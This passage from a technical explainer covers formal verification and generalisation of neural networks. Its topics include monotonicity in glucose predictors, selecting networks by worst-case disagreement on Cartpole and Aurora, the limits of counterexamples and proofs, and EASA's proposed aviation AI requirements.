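The distribution of the data partly supports the explanation. Of the glucose readings, 48 per cent were high, 44 per cent normal and 6 per cent low. The violations were smallest at high levels, where patients often take insulin without eating and their glucose then falls. An engineer could test the explanation by adding reliable meal data to the inputs, retraining the network and repeating the check.

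The third network met the requirement because its weights from insulin to the first layer were zero or negative, and all later weights on those paths were zero or positive. A ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so more insulin could only lower the prediction or leave it unchanged. Whenever training gave one of these weights the wrong sign, the software reset it to zero.

The same argument works for a plain recurrent network with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh units. If the weights from insulin to the memory are zero or negative, and the weights from memory to memory and from memory to output are zero or positive, more insulin can never raise the prediction at any later step. The argument does not carry over directly to an LSTM, because opening the forget gate further raises the cell state if its old value is positive but lowers it if the old value is negative.

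### Other patients and later medical studies

The test data in the glucose study came from the same patients as the training data, with at least three hours between training and test samples. The accuracy figures therefore do not show how well the networks would work for new patients. Even a perfect result on 29 new patients would show only that a network fails for no more than about 10 per cent of patients.

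Later studies have addressed parts of this problem. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) included meals in the inputs of a feed-forward glucose predictor and used formal verification to check eight requirements. Its data came from 30 simulated patients over 40 days. *The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management* (2023) examined the learned effects of insulin and carbohydrates over a period much longer than 30 minutes. It used SHAP scores, which prove nothing about inputs outside the sample.

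Sirman et al. (2026), in *Vancomycert*, consider a drug-dosing system for patients who absorb and eliminate the drug at different rates, depending on kidney function, weight and age. They use the verifier Marabou for the network and a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical arguments, for the patient model. They state that no current network verifier can handle non-linear dynamics, unlimited time or patient variation. This is too broad, since iSAT3 handles some non-linear dynamics and Hosseini and colleagues prove some requirements for unlimited time. But a proof about a dosing network still has to describe the patients it covers.

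### Using disagreement to choose a network

Engineers often have no formula for the correct output, so *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2023) compares networks with each other. The networks are trained on the same task from different random starting weights. The hypothesis is that correct networks make similar decisions on new inputs, while incorrect ones fail in different ways.

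For two networks $N_i$ and $N_j$ and a region of inputs $\Psi$, they define the disagreement as the largest distance between the outputs:

$$D(N_i, N_j) = \max_{x \in \Psi} d\big(N_i(x), N_j(x)\big)$$

A verifier finds this maximum by binary search, checking at each step whether any input makes the two networks' outputs differ by at least a given amount. Each network's score is its average disagreement with the others. The method removes the quarter of networks with the highest scores, recalculates the scores for the rest, and repeats until they are similar. Sixteen networks form 120 pairs, so ten search steps per pair take 1,200 queries.

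Amir and colleagues tested the method on networks that had all performed well under training conditions, then simulated new conditions to see which networks still worked. Some of the networks balanced a pole on a cart (Cartpole), and others controlled how fast a computer sends data over the internet (Aurora).

| Task | Training conditions | New region | Networks that still worked | Result of selection |
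|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | platform from −2.4 to 2.4 | positions from −10 to 10 | 5 of 16 | kept 3, all among the 5 |
| Aurora | initial rate 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's capacity | up to 8 times the capacity | 7 of 16 | removed all 9 that failed |

Three Cartpole networks chosen at random would all have been good only 1.8 per cent of the time. The method also discarded two good networks, which matters little if the engineer needs only one. In Aurora, the first four networks the method removed were the four worst, and it kept the best. In a third task, where a car has to escape from a valley, the selected networks also did better.

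Amir and colleagues also tried replacing the verifier with gradient-based searches, which look for large disagreements by following the slope of the outputs. These searches often missed the largest disagreement, and in most cases the method then selected networks that generalised poorly. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2024) extends the work to networks that learn arithmetic, and reports that verification also outperforms methods based on a network's estimated uncertainty.

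### When networks agree on a wrong answer

Agreement between networks is weak evidence that they are correct if they share a cause of error, such as the same biased training data. Suppose three networks predict how much water a valve drains per step. In the training data, which cover levels up to 100, the valve drains 0.15 times the level. Two networks predict 0.15 times the level at every level. The third never predicts more than 15, which is the valve's true maximum. At a level of 150, the first two predict 22.5 and the third predicts 15. The first two each have a disagreement score of 3.75 and the third has 7.5, so the method removes the only correct network.

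The average rate of disagreement is no more reliable in theory. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that two classifiers that are each wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs can disagree on any share from 0 to $2\varepsilon$. If each is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs, they disagree on 10 per cent when their mistakes never overlap, and may never disagree when they make the same mistakes. In experiments, the disagreement was close to $\varepsilon$. However, Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, show that the condition behind this match can break down as disagreement increases, which is when a warning would be most useful. These results concern average disagreement between classifiers, so they do not refute the method of Amir and colleagues, which measures the worst case.

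The 2023 experiments included no recurrent networks. Aurora receives the last ten observations at once, so it has a fixed window instead of a hidden state. For recurrent networks, the verifier would have to compare outputs over whole input sequences. Two networks with 16 ReLU units each, unrolled for eight steps, contain 256 ReLUs. Controllers that choose different actions would then receive different inputs, so a disagreement found by giving both the same long sequence may be impossible in operation.

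### From one counterexample to "it has not learned the rule"

A genuine counterexample proves that the network breaks the rule somewhere in the region, but it does not show how far the network is from the rule. Suppose a tank controller should open the valve when the level is above 90 but opens it only above 90.01. A solver could report a failure at 90.005, although the controller behaves correctly at almost every level. A controller that opens the valve at random would also produce a counterexample.

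To tell these cases apart, an engineer needs to know the size, frequency and pattern of the violations. The glucose study measured their size at each position in the insulin history and in different glucose ranges. These measurements are much stronger evidence of a wrongly learned relationship than one failed input. Marzari and Marchesini point out that recurrent controllers can differ widely in how often feasible histories lead to a violation.

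### From a proof to "it has learned the rule"

The opposite inference is valid only if the requirement describes the whole rule. A proof that the email network accepts every address and rejects everything else would show that it computes the right function. For most control tasks, nobody can write such a complete requirement.

A bad network can meet a partial requirement, as the memory cell stuck at zero does. The glucose baseline meets the insulin requirement without representing any effect of insulin. The network with constrained weights also meets it, yet 39 per cent of its predictions were off by more than 20 per cent. Engineers built the rule into that network's weights, so training could not have produced any other result. This is a good reason to trust the network on that point, but not evidence that it learned the rule from data.

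Several requirements together give stronger evidence than one. For the glucose predictor, an engineer could add a requirement that a large insulin dose lower the prediction by at least a certain amount, which would exclude a network that ignores insulin. Test accuracy remains useful because it can reveal errors that nobody thought to rule out with a requirement.

### Inside and outside the training data

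The phrase "inside the training data" can have several meanings. Suppose a tank controller takes two consecutive level readings as input, and its training data contain levels below 30 and above 90 that change by at most 10 per step. A reading of 20 followed by 95 lies within the range of each input, but no training example has a similar combination. Two readings of 60 lie between training examples but are not close to any of them.

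Kushner and colleagues use the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the training points, as a rough estimate of where a network should be valid. The second history is inside the hull, although there are no training examples near it. Their own data have a similar gap. Recorded insulin doses ranged from 0 to 5.17 units, but 98 per cent were below 0.1. The doses of 0.21 and 0.31 in the counterexample are well within that range but belong to the remaining 2 per cent.

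When Kushner and colleagues extended the maximum dose to 10 units, the worst violations did not change, so testing on excessive doses did not cause the networks' worst errors. The bracket network of Weiss and colleagues also failed within its training range. It accepted an unbalanced string with fewer levels of nesting than the maximum of 11 in its training strings.

The Cartpole failures differ in that they occurred at positions the cart never reached in training. The pole's physics is the same everywhere on the platform, but 11 of the 16 networks had learned behaviour that did not carry over to these new positions. An engineer can respond by training on longer platforms or by limiting operation to the original one. Limiting the range would not help the glucose networks, because their violations occur at ordinary glucose levels and small doses.

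For a recurrent network, the engineer has to compare whole input histories. In the valve-memory example, every input in the eight-step failure also appears in shorter sequences, and only the length of the failing sequence is new.

### Whether more training examples remove the cause

Adding a counterexample to the training data may correct only that input. If an engineer added 25.net to the email network's training data as a non-address, the retrained network might still accept some of the other 1,295 strings that consist of two letters or digits followed by ".net". Correcting errors this way can be slow. In the bracket experiments, each counterexample extended the automaton by only one level of nesting. A neural network may generalise better from each example, but this has to be checked.

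To check whether retraining on counterexamples generalises, the engineer can collect a family of related counterexamples, add half of them to the training data and test the retrained network on the other half. If the network corrects only the half it trained on, it has memorised those instances, but if it also corrects the other half, it has learned something more general, and the verifier can then check the whole region.

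The glucose counterexample is also harder to use for training. It consists of two histories, and the requirement states only that the second prediction must not exceed the first. Neither correct value is known, so the engineer cannot simply add the histories as labelled examples. A penalty during training could discourage the wrong order, but the thousands of original examples would still contain the correlation between insulin and rising glucose. The engineer can instead add meals to the inputs, which deals with the suspected cause, or constrain the weights, which prevents the error whatever its cause.

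### What aviation certifiers ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers systems that learn from data, and that a second proposal planned for 2026 will apply the framework to specific areas of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements as independent of any particular technology, so they should apply to both recurrent and feed-forward networks.

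The proposal prepares for AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works together with them (Level 2). At Level 2, a system can make decisions automatically under human oversight. An advisory system fits these levels more easily than a controller that acts without supervision.

Earlier EASA guidance introduced "learning assurance", a process that extends the usual software checks to the data and the training. Developers must define the conditions in which the network will operate, which is also the first step in a formal proof. For a recurrent network, the definition should cover the length and order of input sequences as well as the range of each reading.

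The guidance sets objectives but does not specify which methods can meet them. EASA identified several areas that need more research and started the MLEAP project to recommend suitable methods and tools. A formal proof could contribute evidence within the defined conditions. However, certifiers also worry about unintended functions, which are behaviours nobody asked for, such as accepting 25.net as an email address. A proof can rule out an unintended function only if someone has written a requirement against it.
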